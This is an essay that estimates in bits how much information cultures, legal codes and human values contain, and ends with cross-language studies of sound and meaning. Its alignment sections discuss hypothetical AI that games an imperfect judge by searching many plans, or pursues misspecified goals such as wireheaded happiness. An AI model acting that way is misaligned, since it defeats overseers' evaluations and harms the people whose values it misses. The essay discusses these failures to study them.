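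In a society without writing, knowledge is stored only in people's memories. Cole and Scribner (1974) quote the remark that "when an old man dies, a whole library burns". In the imaginary village, an old man's death would destroy the 200 million bits (25 megabytes) that only he knew. The loss is worse if he was the last person to know something that many people used to know.

Cole and Scribner also discuss Eric Havelock's theory that epic poems served as an "oral encyclopedia" for societies without writing. Rhyme, rhythm and repetition made the poems easier to remember by making the next word easier to predict. A singer who knows the form therefore has fewer bits to store, and an audience can tell when a line is wrong. At one bit per character, a poem of 600,000 characters would take less than a thousandth of an adult's memory (calculated here).

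### Chunks of culture

D'Andrade tried to estimate the size of the pool directly. He counted in chunks, the symbolic units that a person can hold in short-term memory, such as a familiar word or a familiar arrangement of chess pieces. He started from a 1969 estimate that playing chess at master level and speaking a language reasonably well each take about 50,000 chunks. Because adults know much more than a language, he considered several hundred thousand chunks a quite conservative estimate of all the cultural information that a typical adult has.

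He based the upper limit on learning time. To learn ten million chunks by age twenty, a person would have to learn more than one a minute during every waking hour since birth. This leaves a range of several hundred thousand to several million chunks.

D'Andrade then supposed that a whole society might know between a hundred and ten thousand times as much as one person, which he said gives a few million to ten billion chunks. The lower figure looks like a slip, since a hundred times one person's several hundred thousand chunks is tens of millions. He calls these estimates highly conjectural, and the multiplier is the most conjectural part. If a third of what an adult knows about her culture belongs to her occupation, a society would need 300 occupations with no knowledge in common to know a hundred times as much as one person, and 30,000 to know ten thousand times as much (calculated here).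 It is easy to believe that a modern country has 300 such occupations, but 30,000 is hard to believe because neighbouring occupations share a lot of knowledge.

To compare these figures with the others, we need to convert chunks to bits. If a language has 50,000 chunks and takes 12.5 million bits, a chunk is about 250 bits. At that size, an adult with 300,000 to 3 million chunks would have 9 to 94 megabytes of cultural information, and a society with 30 million to 10 billion chunks would have about 1 to 310 gigabytes. The figures for an adult are below Landauer's 125 megabytes, as they should be, because his estimate also covers private life. But 250 bits is probably too many for some chunks. An arrangement of four chess pieces takes at most 38 bits, since each piece is one of 12 kinds on one of 64 squares. If all chunks were that small, every total would fall to about a sixth (all calculated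 here).

### Kin terms, plants and animals

Some parts of a culture, such as its kinship terms (the words for relatives), are small enough to count. D'Andrade reports that Anthony Wallace found between 14 and 40 such terms in every society studied, from bands of several hundred people to nations of millions. Choosing one term out of 40 takes 5.3 bits. Wallace concluded that people cannot discriminate more than about six bits, or 64 alternatives, at once. He thought the same limit affected the number of phonemes in a language, cards in a deck, kinds of pieces in a game and ranks in an army.

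If Wallace is right, a big society has more sets of terms than a small one, and different people know different sets, but each set is not much larger.

However, the number of kinship terms doesn't determine how many bits the system takes. In some societies, the word for "aunt" covers a father's sister, her daughter, her daughter's daughter, and so on, so an old man may call a small girl his aunt. A list of everyone the word could apply to would never be complete, but the anthropologist Floyd Lounsbury described such terms in a line or two, with a basic meaning and a rule for extending it. Some kinship systems can also be described equally well by several sets of features, so Kim Romney and D'Andrade asked people how similar the terms seemed in order to find out which set matched the way people think.

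Names for plants and animals can number far more than 64 because people don't choose among all of them at once. They first see that something is a tree, and then that it is an oak. Suppose a community names 1,000 plants and animals. At 312 bits per vocabulary entry, the best guess for English, the names and their meanings would take 312,000 bits, or 39 kilobytes. Knowing 20 further facts about each species, such as where it grows or whether it is safe to eat, would add a million bits at 50 bits per fact. The community's knowledge of these species would then take about 160 kilobytes, roughly a thousandth of what one adult remembers (illustrative figures, calculated here).

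These inventories are shared knowledge, and they are small. If other inventories are of similar size, it would take hundreds of them to fill the 50 megabytes that everyone in the imaginary village knows.

### Measuring the law

A large society cannot keep all its information in its members' heads. Kohler, Bird and Wolpert suggest in *Social Scale and Collective Computation* that developing writing, or another lasting way to record information, may have been an important bottleneck for the growth of societies. Writing also makes part of a culture much easier to measure, and researchers have measured the law more thoroughly than most other institutions.

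The United States Code contains the federal laws passed by Congress. Bommarito and Katz (2010), in *A Mathematical Approach to the Study of the United States Code*, counted 22.8 million words in it in October 2008 and 24.2 million in March 2010, a net growth of about 2,700 words a day. Part of this growth may reflect the schedule of the office that compiles the Code, which updates it one subject at a time and lags behind Congress.

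Agencies also issue regulations, which fill in the details of the statutes. *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) counted only federal statutes and regulations, for the United States and Germany.

| Collection | Words, 1998 | Words, 2019 | Growth in words | Growth in cross-references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | 15.2 million | 21.4 million | 41% | 40% |
| US regulations | 43.9 million | 84.3 million | 92% | 159% |
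| German statutes | 5.0 million | 7.7 million | 54% | 67% |
| German regulations | 3.9 million | 5.4 million | 39% | 41% |

The last column includes only cross-references between documents of the same type. In the United States, most of the growth was in regulations, which by 2019 had four times as many words as the statutes. In Germany the statutes grew faster. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Chicago-Kent Professor Measures Quantifiable Growth of Modern Law* reports similar growth in statutes of 51 per cent in the United States and 64 per cent in Germany between 1994 and 2018.

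Bommarito and Katz counted more words in the U.S. Code in 2008 than Coupette and colleagues counted in 2019, although the Code had grown in between. The two teams split text into words by different rules, so their totals are useful for measuring growth within one study but not for comparing sizes between studies.

US federal statutes and regulations totaled 105.7 million words in 2019. At six characters a word and one bit a character, that is about 630 million bits, or 80 megabytes, which is less than one adult remembers. A person reading three words a second for eight hours a day would need more than three years to read it all, and if she retained 2 bits a second, she would remember about a ninth of it (calculated here). So no lawyer knows all of federal law, although one person's memory could in principle hold it if she knew nothing else.

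### Length and complexity

Computational Legal Studies' *Measuring the Complexity of the Law* (2010) measures the Code's structure, cross-references and entropy as well as its size, because a larger Code is not necessarily a more complex one.

A section's word entropy depends on how often each word occurs in it, not on the order of the words. A section that repeats one word a hundred times has an entropy of zero, while a section of a hundred different words has an entropy of 6.6 bits. Bommarito and Katz found that sections had an average entropy of 5.89 bits and a maximum of 8.65. For comparison, the first two paragraphs of their own paper came to about 6.7. They treat entropy as a rough indicator of how many different concepts a reader has to deal with. It doesn't measure how much law a section contains, because shuffling the words would turn the section into nonsense without changing its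 entropy.

Two results about entropy seem to conflict. Bommarito and Katz found that the entropy of sections rose between 2008 and 2010, and took this as a sign of increasing complexity. Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues (2025), in *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code*, studied the Code from 1926 to 2023, using a language model to correct scanning errors in the older volumes. They found that normalised entropy has fallen, and took this as a sign that legal language is becoming more standardised. Normalised entropy is the entropy divided by its maximum for the same vocabulary, which is log₂ V for V different words.

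Both trends may come largely from the Code getting longer. A longer section can contain more different words, which raises its entropy. But in a very long text, entropy levels off while the vocabulary keeps growing, so the ratio falls even if the drafting style stays the same. Neither trend is strong evidence about complexity until researchers have adjusted for length.

Vocabulary growth is more informative. Jeong and colleagues found that the number of different words in a title, one of the U.S. Code's main divisions, rises roughly with the square root of its length. When a title becomes four times as long, its vocabulary only about doubles. Vocabulary grew slowest in the title on customs duties and fastest in the one that covers the flag, the seat of government and the states. On the whole, shorter titles gained new words at a higher rate.

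Cross-references add few bits but make the law much harder to use. The Code had about 49,000 sections in 2008, so a reference to one takes 15.6 bits. The 82,208 citations between sections that Bommarito and Katz counted would take about 1.3 million bits, or around 1 per cent of the text (calculated here). But a reader may have to follow a citation to another section, and then read the sections that it cites.

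*Measuring the Complexity of the Law* (Katz and Bommarito, 2013) bases its measure on how hard it is to acquire the knowledge in a body of law. It combines structure, language and cross-references into a score and ranks the titles of the U.S. Code by it. This seems closer to what people mean by complexity, but the scores are relative and can't be converted into bits.

### Why text length is a poor measure of an institution

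A legal code contains less information than its length suggests because the text is repetitive. Drafters reuse the same phrases, and regulations often restate the statutes they implement. The estimate of 80 megabytes for federal law assumes one bit per character, as in ordinary English, so the true figure is probably lower.

Changes in length can also have little to do with changes in the law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress reused Title 6 for domestic security. The title had been about surety bonds, and its old contents are now in a chapter of Title 31. Every count that Coupette and colleagues made for Germany fell between 2005 and 2006, probably because the legislature passed eight statutes to clear out old law. The earlier counts had included the removed law, though much of it presumably no longer affected anybody.

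A code's length also understates what people need to know to run a legal system. Coupette and colleagues point out that they measure "law in books" and not "law in action". They leave out court decisions, contracts, administrative acts and legal scholarship, as well as all state and local law. The phrase "reasonable care" in a statute takes about 15 bits, but judges have to work out what it means in thousands of cases. To do that, they rely on what they know about how careful people usually are, which nobody has written down in full.

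D'Andrade thinks this is how most of culture works. A computer program has to specify every step of a task but need not represent its purpose, whereas people usually get a detailed idea of the goal and at most a vague idea of how to reach it. He illustrates this with Delia Ephron's humorous book *How to Eat Like a Child*, which gives exact instructions for picking the chocolate chips out of a cookie, lining them up on one's stomach and eating two per page of a book. Part of the joke is that children do these things without ever being given such instructions.

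He also describes a 1970s experiment in which Marc Eisenstadt and Yakov Kareev taught students the rules of Gomoku, a board game won by getting five pieces in a row. The students then played many games against a computer program. They were keen but won fewer than 20 per cent of their games, while everyone who worked in the laboratory seemed able to beat the program. D'Andrade uses this to illustrate how badly people learn without guidance from others who already have the skill.

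The rules of Gomoku fit in a sentence or two, a tiny fraction of what a good player has stored, but the skill can be derived from the rules, as it can in Go. Other skills, such as chairing a meeting or knowing when a joke has gone too far, have an unwritten part that people must learn from others, and the length of a rule book doesn't indicate how large that part is.

### Hayek on knowledge that nobody writes down

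The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He wrote that nobody knows all of a society's resources and wants, because the knowledge is scattered among millions of people who each have a small part of it. He was objecting to economists, who often describe the economic problem as making the best use of known resources to satisfy known wants.

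Much of this is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is standing idle, who in the office is good at calming angry customers, or which ship is about to leave half empty, rather than scientific knowledge, which experts can collect and teach. Hayek thought that such facts couldn't reach a central planner as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place, quality and other details that often matter for the decision. He concluded that the people on the spot should make most economic decisions, using prices to learn what they need to know about everyone else. When tin becomes scarce, its price goes up and people use less of it, though few of them need to know what caused the shortage.

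Most of the knowledge Hayek described belongs in n × u, the formula's term for what no two people share. One therefore can't find the total by interviewing a few well-informed people or reading everything a society has published. In the imaginary village, a perfect record of what all 500 adults have in common would contain about 0.3 per cent of the distinct bits.

Prices do not make up for this, because they carry so little information. If people could distinguish 1,000 levels of price for each product, one price would take about 10 bits, and the prices of a million products would take about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes (illustrative figures, calculated here). That can be enough to coordinate what people do. But computing adds no information, so nobody could work out from the price of tin alone whether a mine had flooded or a factory had found a new use for the metal.

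Whether this knowledge is part of a culture is debatable, because nobody will teach the next generation that a particular ship was half empty. On D'Andrade's definition, culture would include the shipper's trade, with its customs and its ways of finding out about spare space, but not most of the facts he deals with from day to day. Those facts take up far more bits than the trade does, but they go out of date quickly. Since 1945, companies have also recorded more and more of them in stock databases and booking systems. Hayek's argument still applies to whatever a person knows but wouldn't think of entering into a database.

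### What totals of stored data measure

In 2011, Martin Hilbert and Priscila López published an estimate of how much information the world's technology could store. Such totals measure capacity rather than content, so they don't show how much humanity knows, though people sometimes quote them as if they did.

Human memories are small by this standard. Eight billion people with 10^9 bits each would have a total of 10^18 bytes, or one exabyte, even counting shared information separately for each person. This would fit on a million one-terabyte disks (calculated here).

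Totals of this sort also count copies. If ten million people keep the same four-gigabyte film on their devices, the copies take up 40 petabytes, but the film still contains at most four gigabytes of information. Hilbert and López adjusted their figures for compression, which removes repetition within a file but not the other 9,999,999 copies. Some more recent totals, of the data the world creates and copies in a year, have the same problem.

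Most of the bits in even a single copy of the film have little to do with culture. A screenplay of 150,000 characters takes about 150,000 bits, and the four-gigabyte film made from it takes 32 billion, more than 200,000 times as many (calculated here). Some of the extra bits record the actors' faces, voices and gestures, from which a stranger could learn a great deal about the people who made the film. Many of the others record the exact colour of every patch of sky and wall in every frame.

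## Are human values complex, and can it be measured?

The laws and customs of a culture take many bits to write down, but they might all serve a few simple aims. If so, a reasoner that knew the aims could work out many of the customs. Yudkowsky and others who work on AI safety think instead that human values have no short description, a thesis called the complexity of value.

*Complexity of value*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, states the thesis in terms of description length. If an AI has to act well without ever observing people again, its code must already contain everything it is to aim for. According to the thesis, that part of the code has to be long, and an AI with a goal that fits in a few lines will not act acceptably. The thesis doesn't rule out a short instruction to find out what people want, because an AI with that instruction gets the missing bits by observing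 people, but the reasoner that knows only physics, chemistry and mathematics has nobody to observe.

Yudkowsky defended the thesis that human values are complex in *Value is Fragile* (2009). In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he argued against simple AI designs and recommended that an AI learn human values in detail. Neither text gives the size of human values in bits.

### What people value for its own sake

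The argument that human values are complex usually starts from philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake. Its 18 entries include life and consciousness, health, pleasure, truth, knowledge, beauty, love and friendship, justice, achievement, freedom, security, novelty and a good reputation.

This list has about 600 characters, or about 600 bits for someone who reads English. Someone who doesn't would also need the meanings of its 40 or so main words. At the best guess of 300 bits a word, these would add 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes (calculated here). Even this assumes a mind that already has the dimensions along which meanings differ.

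Arbital claims that nobody could encode the list in one page of Python code. A page of 50 lines with 40 characters each could hold the English list three times, so the claim must be about defining the items. The code would have to recognise a friendship or a just distribution and reject things that only resemble them. Arbital compares this to recognising cats in pictures, which nobody can do with a handwritten rule.

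Trained networks give a rough idea of how many bits it takes to specify human values. The small network that generated an image classifier took about 24,000 bits per category. At that rate, the 18 entries in Frankena's list would take 54 kilobytes (calculated here). The true figure could be much larger, since friendship is harder to recognise than an aeroplane.

### Reducing the list to pleasure

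Monists hold that people value only one thing for its own sake. The best-known monists are hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham, who tried to reduce all human value to pleasure. On this view, people want freedom or knowledge only because these bring them pleasure.

Arbital replies by looking for other ways of getting the same result. A little more freedom usually makes a person a little happier, so an AI that cared only about happiness, and could change the world only slightly, might well promote freedom. A very powerful AI with the same goal would do better by filling the world with brains that are set to maximum happiness and have no use for freedom. If people think this world lacks something, they don't value freedom only as a means to happiness.

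A hedonist can answer that the imagined case lacks nothing. He may say that people recoil from it because losing freedom has nearly always led to misery, and the feeling persists even when the case rules out the misery. More examples won't refute him, since each appeals to the same reactions. But even if he is right about what is good, the reactions are still facts about people. A reasoner trying to find out what humans care about would have to learn them, and hedonism would leave it less to learn only if people's actual preferences followed from pleasure alone.

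Hedonism may not have a short description either. In an Arbital thought experiment, someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a convincing virtual world. The person explaining rejects each suggestion and is soon trying to say what makes a good relationship. A hedonist who accepts the tiny programs can specify his goal in a few lines of code, but one who counts only human pleasure must describe the part of a human brain that feels it.

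The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different single principle, that all human value reduces to better compression of sensory data. This principle is short, but a machine could satisfy it with an endless stream of artificial data designed to become steadily easier to compress.

Arbital also has a general argument against such proposals. Fewer than one in 10^24 strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened by even ten bytes, so a proposal to shrink human values to one line is very unlikely to be right. However, this treats human values as a string drawn at random. Some strings that look random, such as the digits of π, can be generated by a short program.

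The evolutionary history of human values is better evidence that they are complex. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes how natural selection turned various means of reproducing into emotions that people have whether or not those emotions help them reproduce. Selection produced solutions to the problems of food, mates, children and rank as they came up, and nothing required those solutions to follow from one formula. This makes a very short description of human values unlikely, but the right length could still be a thousand bits or a hundred million.

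### A short innate rule and a childhood

Another objection is that although adults value many things, a short innate rule produces those values as a child grows up. The genome's functional content, probably tens of megabytes for the whole body, limits what people can inherit. If Turner is right that genes can't refer to learned concepts, most particular values must form through experience. Genes might then supply only a few drives and a way of learning.

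But a description of the values must include the experience as well as the rule, because computing adds no information. Two children with the same innate rule can grow up with different values, and the difference must come from what happened to them or from chance. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day, a child takes in about 3.8 billion bits, or 470 megabytes, by the age of 18 (calculated here). Most of this has nothing to do with values, so the total is a very loose upper limit on what experience adds to them.

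Arbital considers an extreme version of the objection, in which a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) with only 100 states might re-run the histories of evolution, create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species, and pick out one that resembles humanity. The complete instruction table for such a machine with two symbols takes about 1,700 bits. Even if the species were simply numbered, picking one out of a hundred billion would take only 37 bits (both figures calculated here), just as 13 bits pick English out of a complete catalogue of languages.

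If a machine like this exists, then the description length of human values, strictly defined, is tiny. Arbital therefore restricts the thesis to methods that somebody could and should use. This rules out the machine, because its computation would be impossibly long and would create and destroy vast numbers of conscious beings. The restriction is reasonable, but it changes the thesis from a claim about Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time, to one about the shortest description of any practical use.

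### Leaving one value out

Yudkowsky also claims that value is fragile, meaning that an AI with almost all human values could produce a future worth almost nothing. Fragility doesn't follow from complexity. A photograph may take millions of bits, yet people can still recognise the scene after compression discards most of them. Simple things can also be fragile: a ten-digit telephone number takes only about 33 bits, but one wrong digit can connect the caller to a stranger.

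*Value is Fragile* gives several examples of such omissions. A mind that had every human value except boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another might value the feelings of discovery and love without caring whether it had discovered anything or whether anyone loved it. A mind that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He claims that more than one of these omissions would be ruinous, but not that all of them would.

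The number of bits needed depends on how fragile value is. If value were robust, a rough description would secure most of it. In a hypothetical example from Arbital, a complete specification takes 1,000 bytes, and an AI with 950 of them might achieve 0 per cent of the value instead of 95. The AI could not realistically guess the 50 missing bytes, which can be filled in about 10^120 ways (calculated here).

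Some readers reply that boredom must be universal, because a mind that tolerated repetition would never learn anything. Yudkowsky answers that an efficient mind explores only as much as it needs to, then spends most of its time on the best option it has found. Humans want novelty even when they have nothing left to gain from it.

*On the fragility of values* argues that the damage from misspecifying an AI's values depends on the kind of mistake. If the AI's goal is the sum of complete human values and some unrelated aim, the result can still be good, provided the two are on a suitable scale. On this view, values are fairly robust once somebody has fully specified them, and the danger lies in specifying them wrongly. A reader of the essay added that things nobody aims for can still turn up in large quantities, as carbon dioxide does in the modern economy. This is true, but the economy produces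 carbon dioxide because it is hard to avoid. A powerful AI that didn't value human friendship could probably avoid producing friendship.

The argument for fragility doesn't depend on the AI being a machine, so if it is sound, it should also apply between people. If two people had slightly different values, either one, given enough power, would ruin the future by the other's standards. Whether this is plausible depends on how people's values differ, which researchers have measured.

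### Scales for comparing people

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts values into types, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and compares how much importance people give to each. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression.

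If a survey could distinguish 30 positions on each axis, a country's place on this map would take about 10 bits (an illustrative figure, calculated here). But the map describes only differences between countries. If everyone in the world agrees that it is bad for their children to die, the answers to a question about it have zero entropy and can't distinguish one country from another. The 10 bits would therefore be almost useless to the reasoner without prior knowledge of what people are like.

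### Predicting a person's judgements from a profile

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a written description of someone's values helps to predict that person's judgements. It used datasets in which each person had rated many items, for example whether a comment was hateful. A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a list of values and beliefs the person might hold. A second model read this profile and predicted the person's ratings of other items.

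To measure how much the profile contributed, they trained one version of the second model with profiles and another with no information about the rater, then tested both on people neither had seen in training. The profile's information is how much lower the average surprisal of these people's ratings was with the profile than without it. The paper reports this in natural units, and the table gives it in bits (calculated here).

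| What the raters judged | Uncertainty with nothing known about the rater | Bits removed by the profile | Bits removed by the rater's own earlier ratings | Share the profile keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion questions | 1.42 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 74% |
| Hateful comments | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 76% |
| Toxic conversations with chatbots | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 71% |
| Moral questions | 1.23 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 94% |

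The profiles keep most of what the earlier ratings reveal about a person, but those ratings reveal little. In the first three collections, a profile removes only about a tenth of the uncertainty about a rating. It removes a third for the moral questions, but each rater in that collection is a single value, right or duty that the researchers treated as a person, so a profile had to recover only one idea.

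A profile also carries few bits about a person in total. If it saved 0.17 bits on each of the 77 opinion questions, the sum would be 13 bits (calculated here). That is probably too high, because one political leaning affects many answers and the sum counts it each time.

Sorensen and colleagues then sorted people into groups that each shared one profile. For the opinion questions and the chatbot conversations, eight groups predicted ratings about as well as individual profiles did. Specifying which of eight groups someone belongs to takes at most 3 bits. Two groups kept more than half of the information, and for the chatbot conversations the groups differed mainly in how much offensive language people tolerated. For the comments and the moral questions, two groups did not help and eight kept less than half of the information.

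All these figures are lower bounds on what there is to know, because they measure only what a particular model could use. On the opinion questions, predictions were still improving when the model saw 32 of a rater's earlier answers, the largest number tested. The figures also depend on the quality of the profiles. When a smaller model wrote them for the chatbot conversations, predictions were worse than with no profile at all. Some of the uncertainty will never go away, because people are inconsistent and sometimes give careless ratings that don't reflect their values.

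The study also gives a rough idea of how much raters' judgements have in common. With no information about the comment or the rater, predicting whether the rater will call the comment hateful takes 0.99 bits, as the two answers are almost equally common. A model given the comment but nothing about the rater needs 0.82 bits. Knowing how people in general react therefore saves 0.17 bits, about twice what the rater's profile adds (calculated here). The shared part would presumably be much larger for ordinary judgements, such as whether it is wrong to set fire to a hospital, because the researchers picked these collections partly for the disagreement among raters.

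A profile can also be short only if its reader already has the knowledge to interpret it. When one profile emphasised the collective good and another individual liberty, the model predicted opposite verdicts on refusing a vaccine. It could do this because it had already learned from text what vaccines are for and why people argue about them.

### Compressing choices into principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tries to compress a set of human choices into a few written principles. In each choice, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers often train AI systems on such choices. A language model proposes principles that might explain each choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each principle to all the pairs,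 and the researchers keep the principles that best match the original choices in a final list they call a constitution.

They tested the method on 648 pairs that several people had judged. The language model GPT-4o agreed with these judgements about as well without a constitution as with one, so describing general human preferences to it took essentially no further bits. To make the test harder, they reversed every judgement. GPT-4o then agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed choices on its own and 66 per cent with a constitution derived from 65 pairs and tested on 65 others. When they used all 648 pairs, half of them for testing, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent.

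However, a single bit telling GPT-4o to reverse its choices would have done better than the constitution. If the model agrees with 27 per cent of the reversed preferences, reversing its choices would give 73 per cent agreement, or 66 per cent on the larger set (calculated here). The model already contained most of the information about what people prefer, and the constitution was a rather inefficient way of telling it to choose the opposite.

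The constitutions are not short in description length either. Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions of three principles for two individual users, whose 9 and 12 choices between two answers contain at most 9 and 12 bits. Three principles of 50 characters each take about 150 bits, at one bit per character. At the 61 per cent agreement of the larger test, a constitution saves only about 0.035 bits per choice, so a 150-bit constitution would need more than 4,000 choices to save as many bits as it takes (calculated here). The constitutions do offer a readable explanation, but Findeis and colleagues warn that several different ones may fit the same choices equally well.

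Choices like these may also reflect things that hardly count as values. In two larger collections, a principle that favoured overly long answers matched people's choices about 57 per cent of the time, though presumably few of those people would say they value long-windedness.

### GPT-4 and the size of human values

In his earlier essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device that grants exactly what a wish specifies. If someone wishes for their mother to be farther from a burning building, the device can grant this in ways that leave her dead or badly burned. The wisher cares about more than distance, and Yudkowsky argues that a description of all the judgements a person would make is finite but not small.

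Language models, however, usually understand such a request. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) said that this should change minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. According to Barnett, MIRI researchers had expected it to be hard both to write down a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does, and to make an AI care about that function. He thinks GPT-4 comes close to providing the function, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and get a sensible verdict, but he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about it.

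Yudkowsky responded in a note at the top of his essay that he never thought a superintelligent AI would have trouble understanding or predicting human values. The essay is about how much information has to get into the AI's goals, not its knowledge. Barnett's essay quotes Nate Soares, also of MIRI, who similarly recalled people saying that an AI could learn about human values from Wikipedia, and that the hard part was making it care. A year later Barnett said that he had not changed his mind, though he had been careless with his language. He restated his point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually do what their users mean, whereas people on the forum LessWrong around 2015 expected AI systems to pursue badly specified goals to the letter.

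Other critics replied that a judge as good as an ordinary person is not good enough for a much more powerful AI. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000. This hardly matters when people ask it about a few plans, but an AI that searched through a million bad plans would find about 100 that the judge approved (illustrative figures, calculated here). The harder an AI searched for ways to satisfy a description of human values, therefore, the more bits that description would need.

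None of this settles how many bits it takes to specify human values. One reader argued that GPT-4's size is an upper bound, since the model contains a workable account of human values along with much else. Barnett largely agreed with that summary of his essay, but later said his main point was that developers now had a usable account of human values, not that those values are simple.

The upper bound is very loose. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but the model that predicted ratings for Sorensen and colleagues has about 9 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, these take up 18 gigabytes, about 23 times the capacity of the whole human genome (calculated here). A better test would be to train smaller and smaller models until they no longer judged as well as ordinary people. If a 10-megabyte model still judged as well as they do, human values and the English it answered in would together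 fit in 10 megabytes.

In 2024, replying to a reader of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky suggested that human values might take a few tens of thousands of bits. He said this was hard to estimate and was confident only that the number lay between a hundred and a billion. The top of that range equals Landauer's estimate for everything an adult remembers, so the range rules out very little. Yudkowsky thinks any size within it would pose roughly the same problem. A commenter on Arbital's entry doubted that the degree of complexity matters much in practice. He thought the important question was whether people are confident enough in some simple statement of their wants to commit to it irrevocably, and that they clearly aren't.

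GPT-4's grasp of human judgements shows that the text it learned from contains the necessary bits and that training can extract them. It doesn't show that there are few of them, just as a child's fluent English doesn't show that English takes few bits to specify. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a more recent essay, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. It argues that training on a vast amount of human writing probably gives AI systems human-like concepts of honesty and helpfulness very early, though a system can have these concepts without being motivated by them. Soares had already conceded part of this in the remark that Barnett quotes, accepting that humanity would not be completely foreign to a language model, though it might be to an AI grown from a simple mathematical seed with very little exposure to people.

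## Which of these bits could be worked out without being told

How foreign people would be to an AI depends partly on how much about them it can work out from what it already knows. An AI that knew physics, biology and the layout of the earth would need evidence only for facts that could have been different.

Comparing languages sets an upper limit on how much of a language a reasoner could work out without being told. A reasoner that knows nothing specific to English has to make the same predictions for English as for Hungarian or Lakhota, apart from adjustments for where the speakers live, so it can't derive more than languages have in common. The true amount is probably lower, because languages may also resemble one another for reasons no outsider could guess, such as a quirk of the brain that all humans share but other intelligent species would lack.

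### The sounds of words

A word's sound rarely has anything to do with its meaning. Linguists call this the arbitrariness of the sign. But Blasi, Wichmann and colleagues (2016), in *Sound-meaning association biases evidenced across thousands of languages*, found that a considerable proportion of 100 basic words have strong associations with particular speech sounds. Words for "tongue", for example, contain an "l" more often than by chance. The word lists came from 62 per cent of the world's languages and 85 per cent of its lineages, according to the Language Log post *Common language*.

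A strong association between sound and meaning can still carry very little information. Pimentel, Roark and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Concept-specific Biases in Form-Meaning Associations*, measured that information in bits, using word lists covering 100 basic concepts in 5,189 languages. They trained one neural network to predict a word one sound at a time, and another that also received the concept the word stood for. The drop in surprisal from the first network to the second is the information the meaning gives about the sound. To keep related and neighbouring languages from inflating the result, they divided the world into four large areas, trained on two, used the third to choose the settings and tested on the last.

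When the concept a word expresses was unknown, the uncertainty was about 3.86 bits per sound. Knowing the concept reduced this by 0.012 bits, or 0.3 per cent. The reduction nearly doubled when the researchers separated languages only by family and not also by area, so contact between neighbouring languages probably accounts for some of the resemblance that other studies find.

Of the 100 concepts, 26 had reliable associations. Words for "breast" tend to contain "m" and "u", perhaps because of the shape a suckling baby's mouth makes. "I" and "you" had the strongest associations, partly because pronouns are common and common words tend to be short. For English, the average association was not positive. A saving of 0.3 per cent would be about 1,200 of the 400,000 bits that English wordforms take (calculated here), and a reasoner would presumably do worse on words like "mortgage" than on these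 basic ones.

Links between sound and meaning are stronger within a single language. Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues (2019), in *Meaning to Form*, found a statistically significant link in 87 of 106 languages, and the later paper estimates that it accounts for 3 to 5 per cent of the uncertainty in English, German and Dutch. English, for instance, uses "gl" in "glisten", "gleam" and "glow". But a learner can use that pattern only after meeting a few of the words, since nothing in physics connects "gl" with light.

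In *Sound-meaning associations allow listeners to infer the meaning of foreign language words* (Hayakawa and Marian, 2023), people who spoke only English heard 45 pairs of opposites in nine languages and matched the words to English meanings. They did better than chance in every language. However, a choice between two options gives at most 1 bit, and somebody who chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time gains only 0.03 bits per choice (an illustrative figure, calculated here). The listeners also had human ears and a short list of candidate meanings, which is much more than the reasoner has.

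### How far meanings follow the world

Meanings look easier to work out without being told, because dogs and rivers exist whatever people call them. Two studies of how closely languages agree on meanings reached nearly opposite conclusions.

*On the universal structure of human lexical semantics* (Youn, Sutton and colleagues, 2015) looks at words with several meanings. The researchers used dictionaries to translate 22 concepts to do with the sky and the landscape into 81 languages, then translated the results back. They counted a link between two meanings whenever one word covered both. In Lakhota, one word covers both the sun and the moon. The Japanese word for the sun also has links to divinity and time, and the one in !Xóõ, a language of southern Africa, has links to thirst.

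The links formed three clusters, one about water, one about stone and mountains, and a looser one that included earth, sky, wind and fire. Youn and colleagues then grouped the languages by region, climate, landscape and whether they had a literary tradition. For each group, they built a tree of related meanings. The trees resembled one another more than shuffled trees would, and differed no more than trees built from random samples of languages would. Youn and colleagues concluded that the structure comes mainly from universal features of human cognition and language use.

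The resemblance is real but weaker than that conclusion suggests. For any three meanings, a tree shows which two are closest. The trees for the Americas and Oceania disagreed on 56 per cent of such triples, where shuffled trees would disagree on about 67 per cent. Knowing one region's tree would therefore remove only about 2 per cent of the uncertainty about the triples in the other (calculated here). Some of the disagreement must be noise, since dividing 81 languages into groups leaves few in each.

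An outsider could not always derive the links that groups share. In every group, "sea" and "salt" were closer to each other than to "sun", which anybody who knows some chemistry might expect. But a reasoner could hardly link the sun to divinity without knowing that people worship things.

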